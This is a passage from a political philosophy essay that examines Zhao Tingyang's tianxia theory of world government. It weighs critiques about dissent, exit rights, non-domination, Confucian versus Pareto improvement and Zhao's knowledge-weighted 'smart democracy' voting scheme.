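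*Re-Worlding China*, an E-International Relations essay that quotes Callahan's charge, argues that such critics and many of tianxia's admirers mistakenly treat it as China's property. The essay instead presents tianxia as a way of getting along with strangers without first agreeing on principles. People exchange gifts and courtesies, make concessions when a relationship is in trouble, and wait patiently for those who have turned away. A ruler who loses somebody's goodwill should examine his own conduct before blaming the other person.

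This is an attractive way to deal with dissent, but the essay includes a story in which Confucius fails to follow it. Soon after gaining high office in Lu, he had a rival teacher named Mao executed. Mao was so eloquent that he had drawn away some of Confucius's students. Many historians think the story was invented long afterwards. The essay's lesson is that even saints lose patience once they have power. A court with the power to overrule Confucius could have protected Mao, as could enough time to escape across the border.

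Joyce Liu, a cultural theorist in Taiwan, thinks that tianxia's claim to include everyone helps to hide what happens to people who do not fit. In *The Paradox of Tianxia Co-existence* (2025), she argues that tianxia is a view of the world from a particular position. The centre is empty, in the sense that anyone who wins enough battles can occupy it and claim heaven's mandate. But whoever occupies it brings his own interests and draws his own lines between insiders and outsiders, high and low. Anyone who says that there is no outside is therefore ignoring the people whom those lines exclude or rank low.

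Her evidence comes mostly from the later empires. She describes the *baojia* system, which grouped ten households into a *jia* and ten *jia* into a *bao*. If one household broke the law, the others could share its punishment, so up to a hundred households had a reason to watch one another. The Qing dynasty (1644–1912) combined this system with more than two hundred prosecutions of writers. Liu writes that dissenters had nowhere to shelter, and that peasants rebelled when they saw no other way to survive. A world centre that punished whole sub-states for protecting a fugitive would use the same method on a larger scale.

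Liu also discusses the Qing conquest of the Dzungars, a Mongol people in what is now Xinjiang. The conquest killed about half a million people between 1755 and 1757, and it shows how a foreign war can turn into the suppression of a revolt. Amursana, a Dzungar leader, first helped the Qing army and then turned against it, so the emperor hunted him as a rebel. He escaped to Russia and died there of smallpox. The Qing demanded his body, but the Russians would only let them look at it. The title of a Qing map published ten years later claimed all under heaven for the dynasty, even though Qing power had stopped at the Russian border.

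Zhao can object that the Qing emperors ruled long after the tianxia system had ended, but he weakens this objection by claiming some credit for what came afterwards. According to Liu, he thinks China kept tianxia as its inner structure and grew like a whirlpool, by drawing in competitors who wanted to rule the centre. Liu replies that there were many whirlpools, each with its own centre, and that much of China's growth came from conquest and forced assimilation. Her history also has a weakness. She traces the *baojia* system back to Shang Yang, who introduced collective punishment in Qin while it had six powerful rivals. Having an outside did not prevent collective punishment, and competition for military strength may even have encouraged it.

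Liu challenges the view from the centre with the idea of "surplus" (*yu*, 餘), which she takes from Fang Yizhi, a seventeenth-century philosopher who became a Buddhist monk after the Qing conquest. Fang compared it to music, in which each note is what the other notes leave over, and all the notes are what silence leaves over. The surplus is therefore a position that moves as the order changes, rather than a fixed group such as exiles or minorities, and people in that position can see what the order hides. An oppressed group may later rule and leave somebody else over. Liu does not turn this idea into an institution, but it counts against a centre that permanently settles who belongs and what they need. She notes that Zhao has called his new tianxia a system of "guardianship" with no outside. Guardianship implies that some people are wards, which recalls the paternal government that Kant feared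 most.

### Can moving within the order replace leaving it?

Walter Pfannkuche made the most practical suggestion at the Berlin meeting, which was that people should be free to move and regions should have different laws where their people disagree. He argued that where laws rest on majority support, people can reduce the risk of tyranny by giving everyone a part in public debate and protecting political freedom. But in any large society the majority will ignore some minorities' aims and beliefs, and this is even more certain in a world state with no outside. Zhao's reply in the published debate addresses Pfannkuche's other points but not this suggestion.

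Each remedy depends on the other, because freedom to move helps little if every region has the same laws, and regional laws can trap a local minority that cannot move. Together they could settle many disputes about religion, family life or drugs. They would do less for people who cannot afford to leave, or who would lose their language, land or relatives by going. The European Union gives its citizens a broad right to live in any member state, yet only about 14 million of its 450 million people are citizens of one member state living in another.

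Regional law also cannot settle a question that needs a single answer for the whole planet. If a world centre decides to cool the climate by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, no region can opt out of the dimmer sunlight. If a large country did this today, moving abroad would not help either, but other states could protest, impose sanctions or publish their own measurements. Inside tianxia, they would need the power to do so against the centre.

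A dissenter can also find shelter inside a political union, as the Catalan president Carles Puigdemont did in Europe. In October 2017 he held a referendum on independence that Spain's constitutional court had suspended, then fled to Belgium. Spain charged him with rebellion and issued a European arrest warrant, which normally obliges other member states to hand a suspect over. German police arrested him the following March, but a German court ruled that his conduct would not have been the equivalent crime in Germany. The court would return him only on a charge of misusing public money, and Spain withdrew the warrant. Spain sentenced nine Catalan leaders who had stayed to between nine and thirteen years in prison, though the government pardoned them in 2021.

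Puigdemont was safe because a court in another member state could examine the charge and reject it, and Spain could not punish Germany for that. But his quarrel was with one member, and the Union had no stake in convicting him. To protect the hydrologist, tianxia would have to give sub-states the same power against the centre. Their courts would decide whether to surrender someone for a political offence, and the centre could not cut off a sub-state's water, money or recognition for refusing. Sub-states would also need to issue their own travel papers, so that the centre could not strand a critic as the United States stranded Snowden.

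With these guarantees, moving within the order could replace much of the protection that exile now gives. For people in trouble with their own sub-state, it would be better than exile, because no border guard could turn them back. The guarantees would be less reliable against the centre, which would have strong reasons to weaken them and might control the court that interpreted them. Medieval English law gave fugitives a similarly limited refuge. Someone who reached a church could stay there for about forty days, but then usually had to confess and swear to leave the kingdom, so the refuge depended on there being another country to go to.

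A right to leave the order would be a stronger guarantee. Sub-states could join whenever they liked, as under the milder meaning of "no outside", and could withdraw by a fixed procedure, as members of the European Union can. The centre would then have to keep its members willing to stay, and a state that withdrew could take in the centre's critics. But a state could also withdraw to pollute its neighbours' air or build nuclear weapons, and Zhao wanted to abolish the outside to prevent this.

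## Does minimizing mutual harm protect freedom?

People who cannot leave a political order depend heavily on how it treats them. Zhao relies on two principles, relational rationality and Confucian improvement, to ensure that it treats them well. A world government that followed both would be gentler than most governments in history. But Kant thought a kind, paternal government could still be despotic, so gentleness alone does not answer his objection.

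### Hostility before interest

Summarizing tianxia for the sociologist Hanafi (2024) in *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy*, Zhao said relational rationality gives "mutual minimization of hostility" priority over maximizing exclusive interest. Suppose a tariff would earn a country 10 billion dollars, even after its neighbours retaliated, while a trade agreement would earn 6 billion and anger nobody. A government that maximizes its own interest would choose the tariff, but one following Zhao's rule would choose the agreement, because it would compare the money only if both policies caused equally little hostility. Read strictly, the rule would forbid even a hugely beneficial policy that slightly annoyed one neighbour. Zhao probably doesn't intend that, but he doesn't say how much benefit would justify a given amount of hostility.

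Zhao does not want to abolish self-interest. He told the Berlin meeting that people need individual reason for their own affairs, collective reason for community decisions, and relational reason for resolving conflicts. None can replace the others. In politics and economics, though, he gives relational reason priority over individual reason.

Zhao argues partly that hostility invites retaliation, which is also the reasoning behind his imitation test. In *The Ontology of Coexistence*, Zhao (2012) adds that the best things in life are shared. People cannot enjoy friendship, trust or a happy family by keeping others out, so someone who pursues only exclusive interests does badly even for himself.

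In Berlin he illustrated this with some deliberately odd arithmetic. Two people who fight may end with 1 − 1 = 0. If one of them takes nearly everything, the result is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2. A fair division would be 1 + 1 = 2, but he thinks self-interested people hardly ever reach it. With relational rationality, 1 + 1 can make 3, because people who trust each other do almost no bargaining and gain from each other's help. In Chinese villages, he said, neighbours used to help one another build houses and bring in harvests, without pay or counting who had gained more.

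Zhao says this custom has faded since the 1990s, and that some people came to see it as a burden on their freedom. He regrets the change, but those people had a point, because a farmer who needs his neighbours at harvest time cannot easily quarrel with them, even when he is right.

### Harm without hostility

Zhao usually says "hostility", but Luise Müller spoke of minimizing mutual *harm* when she summarized his view in Berlin. The two often occur together and are easy to confuse, but harm can occur without hostility. British power stations did great harm by acidifying Norwegian lakes, though the people who ran them bore Norway no ill will.

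People can also increase hostility to reduce harm. In 1963 Martin Luther King and other campaigners held sit-ins and marches against racial segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. Eight white clergymen publicly objected that such protests incited hatred. King answered from jail that people like them preferred an absence of tension to the presence of justice. Segregation had harmed Black residents every day, and the city could look fairly calm as long as they put up with it.

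A government that prioritized reducing hostility might have agreed with the clergymen. Zhao could reply that segregation was itself hostile, so the protesters were resisting hostility that already existed. That reading of "mutual" is sensible, but it counts a law as hostile even when polite officials enforce it and nobody complains, and Zhao has not defined the word that broadly.

A world centre could act differently depending on whether it aimed to minimize harm or hostility. A journalist who reveals that officials have been stealing will anger many people, including the officials. A centre that wants to minimize harm should welcome her report, but one that wants to minimize hostility has an excuse to suppress it. Suppressing it would restrict free public criticism, which is one of the five conditions that restrain a ruler.

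### The revised golden rule

Zhao has another rule that gives the people affected by an action more say. Confucius's version of the traditional golden rule is not to do to others what you would not like them to do to you. Zhao told Hanafi that this is nearly perfect, but that it lets "I" decide for everyone what is good. A minister who would not mind having his own letters opened could open everybody else's without breaking the traditional rule.

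Zhao's revised version is "Never do to others what others would not like you to do to them". In Chinese he changes only one character, replacing "oneself" (己) with "people" (人). Under this version, the minister has to find out whether other people mind having their letters opened.

Kant pointed out in a footnote to his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a criminal could use the old rule against the judge, who would not like to go to prison either. Zhao's version makes this problem worse, because the criminal can object just because he himself doesn't want to go, without mentioning the judge's feelings.

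Zhao calls his revised golden rule "strictly reciprocal and symmetric", so it covers slaveholders as well as slaves. A slave does not want to be owned, and his owner does not want the slave freed. Zhao's theory of prepaid rights could settle this conflict, because the owner has violated the slave's rights and so has no claim to be left alone. This is a good answer, but it assumes that people have a right not to be owned, which the revised golden rule does not establish.

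### When everybody must gain

Confucian improvement comes from a saying in the *Analects*. In Zhao's translation, a person is established if and only if he lets others be established, and improves if and only if he lets others improve.

We can state the idea exactly by comparing it with a standard test in economics, named after Vilfredo Pareto. Suppose a change gives each party *i* a gain *gᵢ*, which is negative if that party loses.

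- *Pareto improvement:* no *gᵢ* is negative, and at least one is positive. Nobody loses and somebody gains.
- *Confucian improvement:* every *gᵢ* is positive. Everybody gains.

Taken literally, Zhao's "if and only if" condition holds even when everybody loses, because nobody has improved. He clearly means that everyone must gain. A Confucian improvement is therefore a Pareto improvement in which everyone gains, a condition that many Pareto improvements do not meet.

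Three sub-states, A, B and C, might have wellbeing of 10, 6 and 1, where C is poor because A controls it. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody could measure the wellbeing of real peoples so precisely.

| | A | B | C | Total | Pareto improvement? | Confucian improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 6 | 1 | 17 | | |
| Growth, with C still subject to A | 12 | 7 | 1.1 | 20.1 | Yes | Yes |
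| C becomes free, at no cost to A | 10 | 6 | 5 | 21 | Yes | No |
| C becomes free, at some cost to A | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 | No | No |

Growth passes Zhao's test because all three parties gain. Yet A takes 2 of the 3.1 units of new wealth and C gets 0.1, so the gap between them widens from 9 to 10.9. Zhao disapproved of dividing 2 into 1.8 and 0.2, but his definition allows a split as lopsided as this one.

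If C becomes free and A loses one unit, the change fails Zhao's test, although the total rises and C is five times better off. It would fail even if A lost nothing, because B gains nothing. Zhao made the test stricter than Pareto's so that growth would benefit everyone. But the stricter test also gives more people a veto over reform, including those who benefit from an injustice.

Who counts as a party also matters. If the parties are sub-states, a government could grow richer while many of its people became poorer. If they are individuals, more than eight billion people would have to gain from every change. Even a ban on leaded petrol would have failed that test, because it hurt the companies that made the lead additive.

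Compensation could overcome the veto. C could give up 2 of its 5 units, giving 1.5 to A and 0.5 to B. The result would be (10.5, 6.5, 3), which is a Confucian improvement on (10, 6, 1). The end of slavery offers two similar cases. In 1825 France sent warships to Haiti, where enslaved people had won their freedom and independence a generation earlier, and demanded 150 million francs for the colonists who had lost property. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, it paid slave owners 20 million pounds and the enslaved people nothing. Paying the owners may have been the quickest way to end slavery in the British colonies. But a rule that makes freedom conditional on such payments treats the owners as entitled to keep their position.

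### Slavery and the baseline

At the Berlin meeting, as Zhao and colleagues record, Walter Pfannkuche objected that Pareto improvement cannot be a standard of justice because even slavery allows it. If an owner gives his slaves better food and they work harder, both sides gain. Pfannkuche added that a capitalist may get rich by giving others jobs and wages, but that this doesn't show capitalism is just. Survival, mutual benefit and stability seemed to him weak and vague standards that very different societies could meet.

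Requiring everyone to gain does not remove the objection, because the better-fed slaves and their owner all gain. Zhao conceded that his test, Confucian improvement, cannot guarantee a fully just society. He guessed that Pfannkuche was thinking of equality, and he believes philosophers have attached so many conflicting demands to it that nobody can meet any of them. He still thought his test better than Pareto's or the Kaldor–Hicks test, which a change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

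His concession is honest, but inequality is only part of what is wrong with slavery. A slave who ate at his owner's table and slept in an equally good bed would still be the owner's property. The Kaldor–Hicks criterion has serious faults, since ruining a poor family can count as an improvement if a rich one gains more. But freeing C would count as an improvement under Kaldor–Hicks even if it left A one unit worse off, and under Confucian improvement it would not.

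Müller asked Zhao what baseline he uses to decide whether somebody has gained. Her question is harder to answer than Pfannkuche's, because the choice of baseline can reverse which outcome counts as an improvement. Suppose that before A took control of C, the three sub-states stood at (8, 5, 4). Measured from that baseline, freeing C, which results in (9, 6, 5), passes Zhao's test because each sub-state gains one unit. Growth under A's control, which results in (12, 7, 1.1), fails because C loses 2.9.

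Müller also asked whether Zhao could deduce the conditions of fair coexistence from the logic of cooperation, or whether people would have to choose them democratically. Zhao tried to deduce them. He argued that human beings can say "no", so they can imagine other possibilities and must choose how to live. They want to go on living, which they can do only among others. Avoiding danger to one another therefore comes first, and he thinks Confucian improvement follows from that. He admitted that the argument supplies only a theoretical starting point. It does not settle whether A, B and C should count from today or from before the conquest.

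Zhao might have found a baseline in his own criticism of John Rawls. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have in it. He thought they would accept inequalities that help the worst off. Zhao argued in Berlin that cautious people would insist on equal shares, and he meant this as an objection to Rawls. An equal division of the original 17 units would give each sub-state about 5.7. Both changes fail against that baseline because they leave C with less than an equal share, either 1.1 or 5 units.

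But Zhao does not want equality as a starting point. He told Stefan Gosepath that making everyone equal in everything might cause the "heat death" of civilization. Without some other baseline, a reformer would have to start from the existing distribution, however it came about.

### A ruler who harms nobody

Gosepath pointed out that relational reason might not restrain a party much stronger than the rest. If that party can dominate the others for a long time, it may be rational to do so. It can justify its position with a convincing ideology and win people's cooperation with small favours.

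Zhao agreed completely. He said that morality exists only where everyone is weak, and that humans are lucky that all of them are weak. Here he nearly gives up his case for a world centre. He expects people to restrain themselves because others can retaliate or copy their methods. A centre stronger than everyone else would face much less risk of retaliation, and its subjects could not copy it, because only one institution can be supreme. Its officials would still be mortal, but their office would lack the weakness on which Zhao's ethics depends.

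Suppose such a centre behaves perfectly. For thirty years, the wise director of a world water board allots every river fairly. No court can overrule her and nobody can dismiss her. She could cut off any sub-state's water tomorrow, but she never has. There is no hostility, and everybody grows a little richer each year. Neither of Zhao's two rules gives any reason to object to this arrangement.

Political philosophers in the republican tradition would say that the people who depend on her are unfree. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other". Dahl and Nexø distinguish this from the more familiar idea that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. A slave whose owner never gives him orders is still dominated, because the owner can start whenever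 he likes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the relation between master and slave as perhaps the clearest case of domination, and gives tyrants and their subjects as another common example. Kant's idea of freedom is close to freedom from domination. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he defined freedom as independence from being constrained by another person's choice.

People can be governed without being dominated. A tax collector has power over taxpayers, but they are not at his mercy if the law limits what he can take, a court will hear their complaints, and they can vote for a different law. The water board dominates people because nobody outside it has any control over what it does.

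Some philosophers doubt that unused power reduces freedom. Isaiah Berlin wrote in 1958 that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a large measure of personal freedom. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have argued more recently that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, people under a reliably kind director would lose very little freedom.

This is partly right, since living under a despot who will almost certainly leave you alone is better than living under one who probably won't, and no constitution can reduce the danger to zero. But the director's restraint may depend on what her subjects do. If a sub-state keeps its water only because its newspapers never criticize her, its people are not free to both criticize her and keep their water. Carter and Kramer can count that as a loss of freedom too. The disagreement then matters mainly for a director who would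 leave her subjects alone whatever they did, and people designing a world government could not count on finding one.

### Contentment or caution?

In the 1880s the American railway-carriage manufacturer George Pullman built a model town for his workers near Chicago. It had parks, a library and houses with running water, and his company owned all of it. The economist Richard Ely admired much of what he saw there but called the town "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism". He reported that residents had plenty of grievances, but in ten days of asking he could not find one man who would put his name to a complaint in print.

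The town was quiet in its earlier years partly because the housing was good, and partly because one company could take away both a man's job and his home. A visitor who measured only hostility would have thought the town a success. When the depression of 1893 came, the company cut wages by about a quarter but kept rents the same, and in 1894 the workers went on strike.

Domination makes social trends an unreliable guide to what people want, because people voice fewer of their grievances when they fear their rulers more. This is a problem for Zhao's earlier view that a government could learn what people want by observing such trends carefully. Suppose that in one province 10 per cent of people have a grievance and half of them dare to voice it, while in another 50 per cent have one and only a tenth of them dare. Officials will hear from 5 per cent of the people in each province, so they cannot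 tell consent from submission by counting complaints.

The mistake can also endanger rulers. In November 1989 the Romanian Communist Party unanimously re-elected Nicolae Ceaușescu as its leader. A month later he addressed a huge crowd that officials had brought to the centre of Bucharest to cheer him. People began to jeer, and four days after the speech soldiers executed him.

Zhao does distinguish agreeing from giving in. He argued in 2012 that people may understand an argument perfectly and still not accept it in their hearts, and that words cannot make them accept it. He also held that values become universal only when others adopt and ratify them. But ratification is meaningful only if people can refuse without being punished, and neither relational rationality nor Confucian improvement guarantees that they can.

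### Who could enforce the ethic against the centre?

Zhao's best defence against the kindly despot is his revised golden rule, which forbids doing to others what they would not like. If the people who depend on the water board do not want a director who answers to nobody, ruling them that way breaks the rule, even if she distributes the water fairly and would be happy to live under such a director herself.

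Two more arguments from Zhao's 2009 paper would help. He wrote that even fair play can conceal an injustice if some of the players never accepted the rules. People want to be treated fairly within a game, he argued, but they also want the right to choose a better game than one "decided by a dominating power". He also warned that the world would fall into disorder if any player made the rules. He was criticizing the United States, but the same criticism applies to a world centre that makes laws, carries them out and has interests of its own. Kant made a similar argument for separating powers.

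So Zhao has reasons to oppose unaccountable power even when it harms nobody, but they give less protection to people who have come to like their ruler. A child who has learned at school that nobody could manage the rivers as well as the director may grow up with no wish to control her. The golden rule then no longer forbids her power, though that power is unchanged. A republican would still object, because the next generation may want to withdraw its consent and be unable to.

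Zhao's distinction between what the people's hearts favour and what people want also weakens the revised golden rule. A world government that could dismiss objections as mere wants would bring back the paternal government that the rule seemed to exclude.

Someone would also have to enforce Zhao's revised golden rule. He presented it to Hanafi as a principle of global ethics, and it is not one of his three constitutional concepts. In Berlin he told Robin Celikates that those concepts are political and do not depend on ethical claims, and that ethical value is only a by-product of tianxia. The principle that would best protect people from the centre is therefore not in the constitution. Zhao could add it as a right to reject unaccountable rule, but a court would still have to apply it.

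The European Court of Human Rights gives some idea of what such a court could do. Individuals can bring cases against their own governments, and many governments have changed their laws after losing. But the court depends on states to carry out its judgments. In 2015 Russia passed a law that allowed its Constitutional Court to declare those judgments unenforceable. Other European states could respond, and in 2022 they expelled Russia from the Council of Europe, the organization to which the court belongs, after it invaded Ukraine. States could not respond to a world centre in this way, because the system it led would include every country.

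A tianxia court would need some other way to make the centre obey. Sub-states in the Zhou design paid contributions to the world government. A modern constitution could let them withhold these contributions whenever the centre disobeyed a judgment, and could make officials who carried out an unlawful order personally liable in the courts of any sub-state. The water board's director would then have a reason to obey that did not depend on her character. These measures would fail against a centre willing to seize the money by force, so they would work best if the centre had few forces of its own.

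### Autonomy

In Berlin, Hans Feger, the philosopher who chaired the discussion, traced this difficulty to a difference between Kant and the Confucian tradition. Kant begins with an individual who is capable of autonomy, which means giving oneself a moral law instead of taking it from somebody else. Feger explained that Kant's ideas of law and political freedom depend on this autonomy, because people can be responsible only for actions they were free to choose.

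According to Feger, traditional Chinese thought defines a person by his place in a system of relationships that extends from the family to the whole world. Each position carries duties, and customs and rituals guide conduct more than laws do. The person at the top of the hierarchy is supposed to be the moral example for everyone else. Feger argued that this made Confucian values useful to autocrats.

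Zhao defended part of the tradition, saying it had a place for the single human being, whom Laozi put before the family, the village, the state and all under heaven. But the word Laozi used, *shen* (身), refers to a living person with experiences and moral duties, not to a holder of political rights. Zhao then accepted Feger's main criticism. He said that the lack of a concept of autonomy had brought China many disasters, and that Chinese philosophy should adopt the concept because a good society needs it.

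This was a considerable concession, since Zhao had been harder on Kant in 2012. Kant's categorical imperative tells people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Zhao objected then that someone who applies this test consults only his own mind, and that even egoism might pass it. But Kant had discussed a man who helps nobody and asks for no help. He thought the man could not want everybody to live that way, because he would sometimes need help himself.

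In his reply to Feger, Zhao kept Kant's imperative for individuals and added two more. One covers the conditions people must share to do something together, such as not using a private language in a conversation. The other covers relationships and takes the form of Confucian improvement, in which each side does well if and only if the other does. He said the ethics of tianxia rests on this relational imperative.

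Zhao does not say what should happen when the relational imperative conflicts with autonomy. Suppose a woman refuses to marry the man her family has chosen. Everyone else would gain from the wedding, and her refusal creates hostility between the two families. For Kant, nobody may make that choice for her. Zhao's revised golden rule would also protect her, but under his priority rule people should reduce hostility first, and she could do that most quickly by giving in.

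Zhao's other writings suggest that autonomy would often come second. In 2012 he ranked human obligations above human rights, reasonably arguing that nobody enjoys a right unless others do their duty. He also told Müller that modern people hate dictators but are happy to be little dictators within the limits of their own rights. That describes some people, but the woman who refuses the marriage is not trying to rule anyone. Zhao told Feger that his theory needs autonomy. To include it, he would need to put her right to refuse above the duty to reduce hostility.

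## Would knowledge-weighted voting restrain world rulers?

Zhao's ethical rules give nobody the power to stop a world centre that breaks them. His voting scheme, which he calls smart democracy, does give some people that power, and it is his most specific constitutional proposal. He told the Berlin meeting that a future tianxia would need it. He also wanted a world constitution based on it, with knowledge rather than opinion determining its contents. He argued that no existing constitution has everyone's consent, and that a rational decision would come closest to it.

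### One vote for, one vote against

In *Zhao Tingyang on Democracy*, the historian David Ownby's translation of a 2021 paper, Zhao describes democracy as "undoubtedly better than dictatorship" but thinks it has decayed into what he calls publicracy. In a publicracy, whoever controls capital, media and internet platforms shapes what people think and therefore how they vote. He wants to repair democracy in two stages, starting with the ballot.

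Each voter has one vote for and one vote against, and may use both, either or neither. A candidate's or proposal's score is the percentage for minus the percentage against. If candidate A gets 51 per cent for and 31 against, and candidate B gets 41 for and 11 against, B wins by 30 to 20. If scores tie, the option with more votes in favour wins.

Zhao expects this to protect minorities. In his example, candidate A would give everyone a benefit of N, while candidate B would give 51 per cent of people N + 1 and the rest N − 1. Zhao assumes that most people put their own interest before principle, so B wins an ordinary election. But selfish people would use their second vote selfishly too. If everyone who votes for one candidate also votes against the other, B scores 51 − 49 = 2 and A scores 49 − 51 = −2, so B still wins. When there are two candidates and everyone votes this way, the result is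 always the same as in an ordinary election.

A can win only if some of B's supporters don't object to A and leave their second vote unused. In Zhao's example, B has the support of 51 per cent of voters, and A wins if slightly more than 4 of those 51 percentage points don't vote against A. A larger majority is harder to restrain. If a share *m* of the voters support B and the rest vote for A and against B, B scores 2*m* − 1. A cannot score more than 1 − *m*, even if nobody votes against A. B therefore wins whenever *m* is more than two thirds. The system would not protect a people that made up a tenth of the world's voters if everyone else supported B.

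The rule has more effect when there are at least three candidates. Suppose 45 per cent of voters vote for B, 35 per cent for C and 20 per cent for A, a moderate. B's and C's supporters vote against each other's candidate, and A's supporters split their votes against equally between B and C. Subtracting votes against from votes for gives B 0, C −20 and A 20, so A wins. Candidates would therefore have a reason to avoid making enemies, as Zhao hopes.

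The American philosopher Roger Ames asked Zhao whether a candidate who wins with a negative score has really won. Ames thought that both main candidates in the 2016 US presidential election would have had negative scores. Zhao called the question serious and said such a result is a sign that a society has lost its consensus, but he did not say who should then govern. A world election among candidates from rival powers could easily produce a winner with a negative score.

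### What the committees do

Experts vote in the second stage. In the 2021 version, a science committee and a humanities committee each discuss the public's choices and vote on whether they are feasible. If only one committee rejects a proposal, the public has to wait until conditions are right. If both reject it, the public has to come up with another plan.

Zhao has changed the number of committees. Zarrow reports that *All under Heaven* gives two committees a veto, and Zhao also described two in Berlin. In 2021 he admitted that two might be no better than one, and said he kept both out of respect for the ancient model. He mentioned only a scientific committee when he talked to Hanafi in 2023 and again in his 2024 interview, where he called the scheme "democracy combined with elitism".

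The number of committees affects how well the system guards against tyranny. With two committees, a ruler who controls one can delay a proposal but cannot get a bad one approved without the other. If there is only one committee, a ruler who controls it can do both. Dropping the humanities committee also removes the historians and philosophers, who might know more than physicists about how governments go wrong.

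Zhao is also unclear about how much the experts decide. He writes that they have no power to choose what people want, but in the same paper he gives them "the ultimate power to determine public choices". Experts can easily use a veto to make the choice themselves. If voters approve three plans, with scores of 40, 30 and 5, experts who prefer the third can get it by declaring the other two unfeasible.

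### Jizi's five votes

Zhao takes the idea from the *Book of Documents*, one of the oldest Chinese classics. After overthrowing the Shang, the Zhou king is supposed to have asked Jizi, an uncle of the last Shang king, how to govern. Part of Jizi's answer was that a king with doubts about an important matter should consult his own mind, his ministers, the common people, and two kinds of divination, one with tortoise shell and one with plant stalks. Zhao treats these as five votes. He argues that people then trusted divination much as they trust science now, and that experienced interpreters made it better than guesswork.

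The Chinese Text Project publishes the *Great Plan* chapter with James Legge's nineteenth-century translation, so readers can compare Jizi's advice with the four rules Zhao draws from it.

| In favour | Against | Jizi's advice | Zhao's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | None | Great concord | 1: The best choice |
| Ruler, shell, stalks | Ministers, people | Fortunate | 2: Use with caution if nothing better is available |
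| Ministers, shell, stalks | Ruler, people | Fortunate | 2: The same |
| People, shell, stalks | Ruler, ministers | Fortunate | 2: The same |
| Ruler, shell | Ministers, people, stalks | Fortunate at home, unlucky abroad | 3: One divination against, so possible at home but too risky abroad |
| Ruler, ministers, people | Shell, stalks | Fortunate to keep still, unlucky to act | 4: Not feasible |

The three human votes only partly exclude dictatorship by the monarch, though Zhao says they exclude it. Under his second rule, the ruler and both divinations can pass a measure that the ministers and the people oppose, though the people and both divinations can also outvote the ruler and his ministers. In the original, the ruler can act on domestic matters with only the tortoise shell on his side. Zhao's third rule obscures this because it mentions the missing divination but not the opposition of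 the ministers and the people.

The ruler also had ways to influence the diviners. Under the chapter's rules, he chooses and appoints them, and he consults them only when he has doubts. Another passage gives the sovereign sole control of rewards, punishments and revenues, so a diviner who gave unwelcome answers would depend on the person he had displeased. Zhao notes that the Zhou never adopted the plan, which he thinks did not suit a monarchy, so nobody knows whether it would have restrained a king.

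The modern version removes the votes of the ruler and ministers, leaving one popular vote and two expert votes. No measure can pass without the people's approval. This improves on Jizi's version. But a world order would still have rulers, even if they couldn't vote, because somebody would have to carry out the decisions.

### What the committees could stop

Zhao says his scheme separates powers, since the people decide what is desirable and the experts decide what is feasible. Kant separates making laws from carrying them out, and both of Zhao's stages are part of making them. But Zhao leaves carrying out the laws to a government and bars committee members from important government posts, so different people would do the two jobs. On paper, this satisfies Kant's basic requirement.

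Kant also wanted the executive to serve the legislature, as the Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* explains, and Zhao does much less to ensure this. He gives the government the ultimate power to implement public choices and describes no court that could make it do so faithfully. The director of the world water board could ignore a vote or interpret it to suit herself, and the committees could not stop her because they only judge proposals. Most of what she does would never reach a ballot anyway, and rulers usually mistreat people through arrests, permits and budgets that nobody votes on.

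The committees would be more useful against a tyrannical majority. Zhao worries that voters may elect a dangerous leader, start a war of aggression or pass discriminatory laws. A committee could show that a war would probably be lost, or that a promised tax cut would bankrupt the government. This would help because people often vote for things that cannot work.

Many injustices are feasible. In 1882 the United States Congress passed the Chinese Exclusion Act, which barred Chinese labourers from entering the country. It was popular in the western states, and officials enforced it for about sixty years. Experts who judged only feasibility would have had to approve it. If they had rejected it as wrong, they would have been deciding what people ought to want, which Zhao says is not their job.

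His own philosophy makes it hard to give them that job. In the 2021 paper he accepts as a scientific truth that people need air, water and food, but he argues that this doesn't settle whether a society should guarantee them equally to everyone or give some people better supplies. Either conclusion requires a value judgement, and he thinks the humanities and social sciences contain few universal truths that could provide it. The science committee might therefore agree on every fact about a river and still have no scientific answer to how much of its water each sub-state should receive.

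Even judgements of feasibility involve values. Engineers might estimate that closing every coal power station within ten years would cost 3 per cent of world income. Whether that makes the plan unfeasible depends on how much people are willing to give up, and on who would pay.

### Who chooses the experts?

Hanafi asked Zhao who would nominate the experts, and pointed out that experts often divide along political lines. Zhao replied that nomination is always a problem and has no perfect solution. He would rely on reputation, which he called "an obvious social fact", and choose leading scientists who have won important prizes. He said they would have political inclinations, and that the best anyone could hope for was honesty.

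Reputation has an advantage over appointment by the king because it can arise without a ruler's help, but governments can also create it. The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics and promised quick improvements in harvests. Stalin's government gave him prizes and put him in charge of the country's academy of agricultural sciences. Anyone who selected experts by prizes and positions would therefore have chosen him over Nikolai Vavilov, a much better scientist who had opposed him and who died in prison in 1943.

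An established scientific body can sometimes resist its government. In 1973 forty members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed a letter denouncing a fellow member, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had criticized the government. Yet the Academy never expelled him, even after the authorities banished him to Gorky in 1980. It was not independent enough to free him, however.

Reputation would also distribute power very unevenly across the world. Until 2015, nobody had won a scientific Nobel Prize for work done in mainland China, where almost a fifth of the world's people lived. A committee of famous scientists would come mostly from countries that have long had rich universities. Other peoples might reasonably regard its vetoes as rule by those countries, which is what Zhao wants tianxia to end.

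Zhao says little about how experts would be removed. They would have to publish their finances, and nobody with unexplained wealth could serve. He believes this would keep them independent of business, governments and parties. It would make ordinary bribery harder, but somebody has to decide which wealth is unexplained. If the government audits the experts, it can accuse those who reject the projects it favours. Financial disclosure also would not reveal whether an expert votes out of fear, ambition or loyalty.

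The philosopher Christian Neuhäuser raised a related problem in Berlin when he asked how tianxia would control companies, which he said make up more than two thirds of the world's 200 largest economic units. Companies also employ scientists, fund laboratories and sponsor prizes, so they can influence reputations without secretly paying anyone. Zhao replied to Neuhäuser that he had done little research on companies, even though he thinks capital and technology have taken over democracy.

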